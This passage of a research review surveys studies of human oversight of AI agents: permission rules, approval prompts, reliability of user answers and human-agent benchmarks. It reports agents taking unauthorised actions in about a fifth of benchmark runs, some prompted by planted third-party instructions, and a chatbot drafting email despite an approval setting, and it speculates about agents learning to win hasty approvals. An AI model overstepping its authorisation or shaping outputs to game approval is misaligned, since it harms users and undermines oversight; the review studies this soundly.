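*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether permission rules help people who don't work in software. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the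 person for review. A third group first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model chooses what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide on actions in advance. These participants set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. People who had to approve every action allowed only 40% of the unrequested ones. Only 10 of 35 people wrote a rule against reading private data, although every attempt to do so in the simulation was unrequested and such a rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task.

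It isn't clear why the people with rules approved more. Having written rules may have made them feel protected already. The strictest people had forbidden some actions outright and never saw those prompts, which would also raise the approval rate among the rest. Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the rules group. The difference between rules and the model's selection was also not reliable after correction for multiple tests.

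People caught far more in this study than in Anthropic's. They answered at most 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Human review may therefore work reasonably well when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing. The group with 10 prompts blocked no more than the group with 18, so reducing the number of prompts was not enough by itself.

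Rules also need to be easy to inspect and change. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they found no way within the app to permanently revoke access to a folder. Users of commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not see or control.

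### Agents that exceed their authority

Rules and prompts cover only the actions someone thought to list. For everything else, the agent has to work out what the user has authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get this wrong, using 286 tasks expanded from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority.

Each task has an instruction, a description of success and a list of specific actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. The software allows both, so the test shows what an agent does when nothing stops it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses permission for any action on the list.

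Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

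The agents also seemed to overstep about as often whether or not the action was harmful. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action did direct harm and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. An approval prompt that appears only before harmful actions would therefore miss many unauthorised ones.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This association may not be causal, because agents that ask may be more cautious in other ways, and some tasks may make both asking and restraint more likely. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas people in Yan's study who were asked to approve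 each action allowed 40% of the actions they had not requested.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious instructions from a third party. The 19.2% figure is therefore not the rate to expect in everyday use, although the researchers write as if one in five delegated tasks would go wrong. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

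### When supervision weakens the supervisor

Better prompts may not be enough if using agents makes people worse at judging them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design does this. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

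They argue that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while also judging every step the agent takes towards it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Over time, users also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. For example, a manager who no longer prepares quarterly reports may stop noticing when the October figures look odd.

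Training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired person's quick "yes" rewards the agent for whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but have not observed it.

The paper presents an argument without a new experiment, and it draws much of its evidence from aviation, medicine and other uses of AI. Anthropic's results support its claim about fatigue more than its claim about lost skills, because a single session is too short for skills to fade. Automated checks should reduce fatigue by reducing the number of prompts, but they also give people less practice, which could leave them less prepared for the rare decision that still reaches them.

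Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies:

- **Useful friction:** people record their own view before they see the agent's, or state what assumption an approval rests on.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** the agent groups related actions into one review, and software checks whatever does not need human judgement.
- **Monitoring:** the organisation tracks whether reviews are getting faster while approvals stay constant, and plants known errors to see whether people catch them.
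- **Training:** people regularly do the work without AI and practise evaluating its output.
- **Scheduling:** breaks, shifts and rotations limit how long anyone supervises.
- **Roles:** reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving the work, and do not have productivity targets that punish careful review.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. People learned to use search engines sensibly and may adapt to agents too, but a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions. Better explanations could help, but they take time to read and can be wrong. More reliable agents might need less supervision, but the researchers see no evidence yet that such agents will need none.

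The remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors look especially promising because they measure whether people notice problems, not just whether they click. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a person answers 50 a day, they would see a real danger about once in 20 working days. Planting one error a week would give them four more chances to practise in that time, and would help the company estimate how many dangers they would miss.

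For the quarterly report, the easiest fix is probably for the manager to write down which months it should cover before opening the draft. A manager who has just written "August to October" is much less likely to approve a report that begins in July.

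## How reliable people's answers are

A manager who writes down the months a report covers before opening the draft can still get them wrong, for example by forgetting that the company moved its fiscal year in the spring. Asking a question is less useful when the answer is less reliable, so an agent should treat the person as a fallible source, like a database that may be out of date.

### How answers go wrong

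Sometimes people don't know the answer, or remember only part of it. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports a factory's normal capacity but overlooks the overtime already scheduled. An agent that relies on this figure may outsource orders that the factory could have filled, even though its calculations are correct. Other questions are too hard for most users. *Asking What Matters* contrasts a question about the internal state of a program's cache manager with "Can you provide more details?", which is easy to answer but yields little information.

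People also misunderstand. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed customer-service conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They judged the user to be the main cause of failure in 62% of the real conversations and 40% of the simulated ones, and attributed the difference to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance. But the agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, may also have misread good answers. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

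The person may also hand the decision back to the agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method with a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The method still gave more correct answers than the methods it was compared with when the agent decided for itself when to stop asking. With the quarterly report, such a reply leaves the agent as unsure as before, but the agent may wrongly treat it as confirmation.

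### Omitting the fact that matters

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people leave out the decisive fact. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An "operator" has notes on the missing information, for example that one vehicle must return by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

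Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After an incorrect plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model with ordinary instructions played the operator, the figure was 7%.

Participants had the facts in front of them, software that checked each plan, and an optional helper that pointed to the relevant note. Real experts would have to rely on memory, so they might omit more. But the rules limited participants to answering questions about a specific object, which may have discouraged them from volunteering a correction. They also had no stake in the plan, whereas a manager who needs the report has a good reason to explain what is wrong with it. So the 43% is a poor estimate for everyday work, but the gap between people and the simulator is harder to dismiss because both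 had the same rules.

#### Asking about facts that change the plan

Ask2Decide also measures whether agents ask about the right things. For each hidden fact, a program calculates the regret, which is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds:

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the planning problem without the fact, $\theta_1$ is the same problem with it, and $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$, which ranges from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an unworkable one. Like value of information, regret is zero when the answer would not change what the agent should do, but it is based on the worst case instead of the average.

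In one task, two vehicles have new return times. An agent that knows only the records has a regret of 0.353 from not knowing the first time. Not knowing the second adds no regret, because the same plan is best either way. A fact can also affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend.

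Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator calibrated on the human sessions. Before submitting their first plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-looking facts that did not. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, hardly asked anything. On 17 large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar-looking ones, despite asking roughly 11 questions per task.

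Depending on the model, 58–98% of first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when the model had every fact from the start. Some of this gap comes from the benchmark's rules, under which the operator would not answer "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well answer that question with the missing fact.

### Calibrating the simulated operator

To produce each reply of the calibrated operator, CalOp, a program first decides how the operator will behave, based on how often some of the human participants accepted plans, rejected them, gave hints or stated corrections. The program also sets a target length and a maximum number of facts. A language model then selects the notes the agent asked about. Finally, the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

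| | People | Ordinary simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Average number of hidden facts a reply reveals | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Average loss from the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On average across 11 measures of how the operators replied, CalOp differed from people about half as much as the ordinary simulator did. This comparison includes the replies that Tang and colleagues used for calibration, so CalOp might match new people less closely. In a separate check, 1.1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented.

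More realistic replies had mixed results. In a comparison on 24 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switching from the ordinary simulator to CalOp raised the number of unworkable first plans from 14 to 16 and unworkable final plans from three to four. But optimal final plans also rose, from 17 to 20. With one run per task, most of these differences could be chance.

The agent's first plan was unworkable less often with people (32.9% of sessions) than with the ordinary simulator (48.5% of runs). Its final plan was unworkable slightly more often with people, in six of 79 sessions (7.6%) compared with four of 66 runs (6.1%), but these counts are small. Omitted corrections may have done little harm here because a rejection without a correction still prompts the agent to look for a mistake, and the agent can ask another question.

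### Accepting faults after answering questions

A person can answer every question correctly and then check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people recruited online. Half answered two clarifying questions before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation straight away.

Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week but had not said who should install it. The assistant could ask about this preference, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Each person saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.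 The researchers had prepared the text in advance, so questions did not change how often the recommendations were faulty.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
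| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Across all recommendations, questions raised the acceptance rate from 46% to 60% (0.38 standard deviations). The difference in review time was larger (0.54 standard deviations). Trust ratings did not differ reliably, so a survey about trust might not detect the change in behaviour. People who answered questions named the planted fault less often (30% against 38%), but this difference could be due to chance.

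The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when its fault was in a part covered by a question, and 23% named the fault. When the fault was elsewhere, 43% accepted the recommendation unchanged and 37% named the fault.

Feeling understood is only one possible reason, because the recommendations also followed the preferences people had just given. When the assistant had not asked, it picked preferences at random. People who were asked therefore had fewer reasons to request changes, and requests fell from 19% to 11% of cases. The experiment cannot separate the effect of answering a question from that of receiving a better-fitting recommendation. The participants also didn't have to live with the apartment or the lock, and people might check more carefully when they do.

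Clarification can still reduce the number of mistakes that people miss. At these acceptance rates, it does so if it makes faulty results more than 25% less common, because accepting 52% of three faulty reports lets through as many as accepting 39% of four. Asking which quarter the report should cover could easily reduce reports with the wrong months by that much. But it wouldn't fix an outdated mailing list, which the manager may then be more likely to overlook.

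### Wording questions and checking answers

Researchers have tested few of the obvious ways to word a question better. Zheng and colleagues' experiment used only closed questions, with two options that each stated a benefit and a drawback. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and few found them much effort to answer. But without open questions for comparison, the experiment cannot show which kind works better.

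An agent could reasonably ask a closed question when it can list the likely answers, as long as the options include "something else" and "I don't know". Without those options, a manager who wants only October's figures may have to pick a wrong answer, and one who isn't sure when the fiscal year begins may have to guess. An open question is better when the agent can't identify what it might have missed.

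The agent could also show what each answer would lead to. If it asked "Fiscal (August to October) or calendar (July to September)?" instead of "Fiscal or calendar?", the manager could notice a mistaken belief about the fiscal year. This is also a proposal, because the Caper experiment showed the effects of each answer to a language model, not to people.

Another untested proposal is for the agent to state a default, such as "I'll use August to October unless you tell me otherwise." The agent can then keep working, and a busy manager who agrees doesn't have to reply. But a manager who doesn't reply may just be in a meeting. So the agent could use a default for the tables, which it can rebuild, but should wait for an answer before emailing clients.

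#### Checking against other evidence

Agents often seem to trust what users tell them without checking it. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for simulated users who made agents fail even though the tasks remained solvable. These users lowered average scores in all 28 combinations of seven agents and four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. When users gave little information or left an agent's assumptions uncorrected, the failures often involved agents relying on unverified reports from the user.

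Xie and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult users, so the same drop shouldn't be expected with an average person. The size of the drop also depends on which model simulates the user. On phone-support tasks, GPT-5.4's loss shrank from 25 points to four or five when other models played the same difficult user.

She and colleagues tested an agent that checks answers before using them. It keeps a ledger of each fact, its source and whether it is settled, and compares values, units, dates and the authority of the source. If a reply is partial or conflicts with other information, the agent asks again. Given 323 flawed descriptions of business problems, it produced a fully correct description 89–92% of the time, whether the simulated user's replies were complete, partial, uncertain, mistaken or conflicting. This is decent evidence that an agent can recover from a poor first answer, though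 the test did not isolate the ledger's benefit. The agent could also always get the right fact by asking further questions, whereas a real planner might repeat the same wrong figure.

A second source can also show the agent when to ask again. In the earlier example, the manager, who is right 90% of the time, answered "calendar." That left the agent 79% sure of calendar quarters. Suppose it then finds the finance department's schedule, which is right 80% of the time and independent of the manager's answer. If the schedule agrees, the agent's confidence rises to about 94%. If it disagrees, confidence falls to about 49%, and the agent should show the manager the conflict.

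#### Keeping the person's attention on the result

Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants show which requirements they have checked and which parts still rest on assumptions. They warn against marking a whole topic as covered, because that could make people check even less. They also suggest that the software add checks to the parts of a result that its questions were about, and ask the person to compare the result with a specific requirement. Their experiment did not test these ideas. For the quarterly report, the agent could write above the draft that the manager chose the quarter but nobody has confirmed the mailing list.

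### Which simulated results this weakens

Many experiments give the simulated user the missing fact and have it state that fact whenever the agent asks a suitable question. These experiments, including those by Pu and colleagues and those on HiL-Bench, probably overstate how much asking would help with real people. Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers and found that the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The agent succeeded less often with four models built specially to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing.

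Results that depend on a person explaining a failure are especially vulnerable to unreliable answers. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a simulated user who could see evaluation signals gave targeted feedback after failed runs, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 73.0%. When the agent retried with only a pass-or-fail signal, the rate rose to 64.5%. If people left out the useful part 43% of the time, as in Ask2Decide, the rate with feedback might be about 69%. This is a very rough estimate, since the 43% comes from different tasks.

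Simulated users can also make asking users look safer than it is, because some, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, never approve an unauthorised action. After clarifying a request, people can feel understood and become less careful, so they accept faults. Tests will miss those faults if the simulated user is built only to supply facts.

Tests sometimes underestimate how useful questions are. The contradictory answers in PersonaCUABench probably had this effect, and strict simulators that reject broad questions have a similar one. Ask2Decide's agent made fewer unworkable first plans with people than with the ordinary simulator. Seshadri and colleagues found that agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed. They chose those tasks because of the failures, however, so some improvement was likely by luck alone.

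Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but the simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Their results come from customer service and may not apply to programming. For programming, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers another check, in which users of coding agents watch replays of their own sessions and judge whether the simulated version of them makes requests and reacts as they would.

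## Measured effects on success, time and cost

To measure the value of human input, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, and count the time people spend helping. They also need to know why the agent improved. The manager's input on the quarterly report could help for several reasons, and researchers need a separate comparison to test each one.

| Why the agent does better | Example | What to compare it with |
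|---|---|---|
| It learns a missing fact | The manager says "fiscal" | A run that has the fact from the start |
| It benefits from expertise | The manager sees that October's sales look too low | Feedback from someone without that expertise |
| It gets another attempt | The agent rebuilds the tables after a complaint | A second attempt without advice |

Extra attempts can account for much of the improvement seen with feedback. In the GPT-5 test from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, a retry without advice produced nearly half the gain of a retry with targeted feedback. None of the studies below makes all of these comparisons, and most do not measure the time people spent.

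### HAS-Bench

HAS-Bench, published in July 2026, compared full automation with an equal partnership between the agent and a simulated user. Wu and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, both ways on its 397 tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the user. Partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 in partnership | Average change, five models (points) |
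|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 13.3% | 66.7% | +17.3 |
| Retail | 94 | 34.0% | 42.6% | +12.3 |
| Coding | 115 | 39.1% | 52.2% | +11.1 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7.4% | 33.3% | +5.9 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2.0% | 9.0% | +2.8 |
| Airline | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | +0.6 |

The average weights each domain equally. Weighting each task equally gives almost the same result, 8.6 points, but lowers GPT-4.1's gain from 16.9 points to 12.8, because its large improvement in research comes from only 30 tasks. The model's loss of 6.5 points on airline tasks comes from two tasks out of 31, and its partial credit in that domain rose.

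These net changes include some losses. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4.1 completed 73 tasks in partnership that it failed alone, and failed 22 in partnership that it completed alone. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

#### Which models gained

Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, did not improve (−0.2 points). On coding tasks, the simulated user took 41% of the steps in its runs, but the model still could not do the work. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the research tasks in either condition. When partnered with the user, it usually consulted them very little before submitting a proposal.

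How well an agent works alone does not reliably predict how much it gains from help. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 under full automation (18.0% and 18.7%, averaged over the domains), but gained only about 2.5 percentage points from partnership.

#### Where the gains came from

HAS-Bench favours human input by design. Wu and colleagues told their reviewers to exclude any task that an agent could complete identically without a person. The simulated user often had facts that the agent lacked, and its instructions described the desired outcome and how to judge it. A real manager may recognise good work but rarely has explicit criteria for judging it. Without runs in which the agent had every hidden fact from the start, we cannot tell how much of the 8.4-point difference comes from the user supplying missing facts.

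In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tasks it had failed alone, allowed only one kind of input at a time, and counted how many it could now complete. When the user had an unstated requirement, GPT-4.1 completed 29% of the tasks with clarification alone and 17% with correction alone. When the work needed repeated checking, it completed 14% with clarification and 31% with correction. With all three kinds of input allowed, it completed 21% of the first group and 24% of the second, less than with the better single kind in each case. The groups are small, but the results suggest that extra ways to interact can distract an agent.

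#### When the user takes the initiative

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with a user who volunteered information, on the coding and research tasks only. This raised the success rate from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. The agent completed 27 tasks that it had failed in equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had completed. A language model attributed seven of those 13 failures to information that came too early and six to information that was redundant or distracting.

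The user sent a prepared message at a fixed turn, whatever the agent was doing. A real person can watch and choose a better moment, so the 13 failures are better evidence of the effects of badly timed advice than of the effects of initiative in general.

Changing only the simulated user's personality moved GPT-4.1's success by up to 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining. On a 60-task sample with no human users, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15.0% of the time alone and between 26.7% and 40.0% of the time with a simulated user, depending on which of four models simulated the user.

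### HAS-Bench's safety gain

On 35 tasks that involve sensitive actions, partnership raised the safety rate by 26.9 points on average. Much of this gain follows from how Wu and colleagues define safety. A run is safe if the agent takes no protected action, such as changing a booking, without a logged human approval. An agent under full automation cannot request approval, so it counts as unsafe even if it changes a booking correctly, and as safe if it does nothing.

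The experiment that allowed only one kind of input at a time supports this reading. GPT-4.1's safety rate was 100% when the user could only approve or refuse actions, 54% when the user could only correct work, and 51% when the user could only answer questions. Despite its perfect safety rate, the agent with approvals alone earned the least partial credit on these tasks.

The result shows that agents usually request approval when they have a tool for it. GPT-4.1 still scored 97% with all three kinds of input available. But the score does not reflect whether the approved action was right. Researchers would have to count the wrong bookings and wrong emails in both conditions to find out how much harm approval prevents.

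### Expert feedback on real jobs

*UpBench* replaces the simulated user with professionals. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, built the test from 322 jobs that clients there had paid freelancers to do. The jobs included data entry, translation, engineering and programming. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria per job and graded the agents' work. When an attempt failed, the agent could try again with the expert's comments on each criterion.

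| Model | Succeeded at first | After expert feedback | Retried jobs that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

A job counted as successful only if it met every criterion that the experts had marked critical or important. The overall figures slightly understate the effect feedback could have, because some failed jobs were never retried.

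Yi and colleagues did not let the agents retry without feedback, so, as they acknowledge, their results do not separate the benefit of advice from that of a second attempt. If the split were the same as in the GPT-5 computer-use test, advice would account for roughly 6 to 8 of the 11 to 14 points gained. This estimate is rough because the GPT-5 test used different tasks and feedback from a simulated user. Yi and colleagues also had the evaluator who gave the feedback grade the revision, which could make the grading more generous.

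The agents were basic even by 2025 standards and had no web access, and the jobs were short and fixed-price, so the absolute success rates are out of date. However, the jobs and the experts' comments were real, so the improvement is better evidence about human help than a similar gain with a simulator.

Reviewing the work also takes expert time. The instructions were to write criteria that someone could check in less than one or two minutes each, so grading a job with 20 criteria could take up to 40 minutes, before the expert writes any comments. For a small job, that may be a large share of the time needed to do it by hand.

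### Working with people throughout a task

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gave people and agents a shared workspace in which either could act or send a message at any time. Together they planned trips, wrote the related-work sections of research papers, or analysed tables of data. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

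These are large margins, especially for travel, where a good plan depends largely on the user's preferences. But the comparisons favour collaboration because each used the best collaborative agent, and people may prefer a plan partly because it contains their own ideas. Communication failures occurred in 65% of the real sessions, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40%. The models were from 2024, so newer agents may communicate better.

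The simulated tests were less favourable. On travel planning, the basic collaborative agent with GPT-4o delivered a plan in 74.5% of cases, compared with 87.3% for the autonomous agent, because some pairs ran out of steps. The plans it did deliver scored higher, 0.641 against 0.591. But if undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores higher, 0.52 against 0.48. On data analysis, the same collaborative agent delivered less often and scored lower.

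Shao and colleagues measured delivery, quality, initiative and satisfaction. None of these measures shows how long people spent getting a better travel plan. Someone who enjoys planning trips may not mind spending an extra hour on it, but a manager who needs a quarterly report probably would.

#### Professionals using Claude for their own work

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, October 2026) does record time, and it uses much newer agents. In the study, 50 professionals from 40 occupations worked with Claude on problems from their own jobs. Each problem needed professional knowledge, at least five steps and at least an hour of work. The 100 recorded sessions lasted 115 hours in total, or 69 minutes on average.

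Annotators examined 692 agent outputs and found that people used 65.9% of them unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Lawyers modified 41% of the outputs they received, far more than most users. In one session, an architect asked for a floor plan, kept its division of the rooms, and rebuilt the walls in a design program to fix the lobby. The agent had no access to that correction because it happened outside the chat.

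People rated the quality of the output 5 out of 5 in 53.5% of sessions and 4 in another 31.0%, and their ratings of satisfaction with the collaboration were similar. Satisfaction tended to be slightly lower when people worked in parallel with the agent. This may be because keeping track of both their own work and the agent's takes effort, or because people work in parallel when the agent is slow.

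Kolab had no sessions in which professionals worked without the agent or the agent worked without them, so the 69 minutes cannot show whether anyone saved time. An output that people used unchanged was not necessarily correct. In the recordings, people changed or threw out about a third of what the agent produced, so they were doing more than approving it.

Agents would find it hard to predict which outputs people will reject. Hayati and colleagues asked models to predict from recordings what people would do with each output. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that people would use 71% of the outputs they rejected. An agent that predicts this poorly cannot reliably reserve a person's attention for the work that needs it.

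### Directing a research agent

Human direction may matter most when the goal itself is open. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent build benchmarks that test other AI research agents. The agent ran on Muse Spark 1.1 and revised each benchmark over ten rounds. A lower score on the result means a harder benchmark, which is useful because a test that every model passes cannot tell them apart. These are the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the tests:

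| Human direction before the work began | Benchmark | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

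The 98.0 is a poor baseline because it comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. The difference between 98.0 and 83.1 therefore mixes the effect of human direction with that of a different topic. Comparing one sentence with detailed instructions is fairer because the topic stays the same, though people also selected the source material in the detailed version. With only ten tasks in each benchmark, a gap like 90.7 to 84.4 could easily be due to chance.

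In a cleaner test, the agent had to build a third benchmark, made up of tasks about repairing programming errors that quietly make a model's training worse. After five rounds the tasks were still too easy, so Li and colleagues split the run into two copies. One continued alone. In the other, a person told the agent to make the tasks take several hours, to use complete program files instead of excerpts, and to test how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the unaided version and 64.2 on the version built with human feedback. A model that took no part in building the tests scored 83.8 and 48.8, respectively.

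Both copies had the same sources and the same number of further rounds, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. The difference looks like a real benefit from expertise, but it comes from one split of one run, and asking for longer tasks is a fairly direct way to get harder ones.

A benchmark can be hard but invalid, so Li and colleagues had a language model reject invalid versions. One rejected version, from the peer-review benchmark, scored 47.4 but failed the check on whether its tasks were feasible. They expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

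### People and AI compared with either alone

The studies above mostly compare an agent working with a person to an agent working alone. An older line of research uses a stricter test, comparing the combination with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse on this test on average, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). It still did better than people alone, by 0.64.

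The effect of combining a person with an AI depended on which was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did better than either alone when the person was better (+0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One reason is that people do not know when to trust the AI. In a mammography experiment described in the same paper, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

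These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies, taken alone, showed no overall effect, and that combinations of humans and AI did better at creating content than at making decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to the 2024 work, still reports that combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an effect of −0.35 across 171 comparisons. Results varied greatly between experiments.

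A single average probably does not apply to agents, because a task involves many separate decisions, and human input can improve one and worsen the next. The manager knows better than the agent which quarter the company means, so asking should help, as in the experiments where the person was better. The agent may be better at adding up 12 tables, and a manager who overrides its sums could make them worse. Permission checks are similar, since automated checks caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment.

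UpBench's results also look weaker under the stricter test, because a freelancer had completed every job to the client's satisfaction. People alone would probably have done better than the 51.2% that Claude reached with expert feedback, so the reason to use the agent would be to save the freelancer's time.

### A break-even calculation

Yi and colleagues give a formula for deciding when extra human help is worth its expense. If one way of working succeeds with probability $s_L$ and costs $c_L$, and another succeeds with the higher probability $s_H$ but costs $c_H$, the second is better when a successful result is worth more than

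$$V^* = \frac{c_H - c_L}{s_H - s_L}.$$

If the only added cost is $m$ minutes of someone's time at $w$ dollars a minute, this becomes

$$V^* = \frac{m\,w}{s_H - s_L}.$$

On UpBench, feedback raised Claude's success rate from 39.8% to 51.2%. If an expert's time cost $1 a minute, the agent's computing were free, and reviewing and commenting took an average of 20 minutes per job, feedback would be more profitable than using the agent alone only for jobs worth more than about $175. At five minutes per job, the threshold would be about $44.

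The expert could also do the job alone. Suppose that takes an hour and succeeds 95% of the time. The table shows the expected value of each option after subtracting the cost of the expert's time.

| Value of the job | Agent alone | Agent with 20 minutes of feedback | Agent with 5 minutes of feedback | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $15.90 | $0.50 | $15.50 | −$22.00 |
| $100 | $39.80 | $31.20 | $46.20 | $35.00 |
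| $150 | $59.70 | $56.80 | $71.80 | $82.50 |

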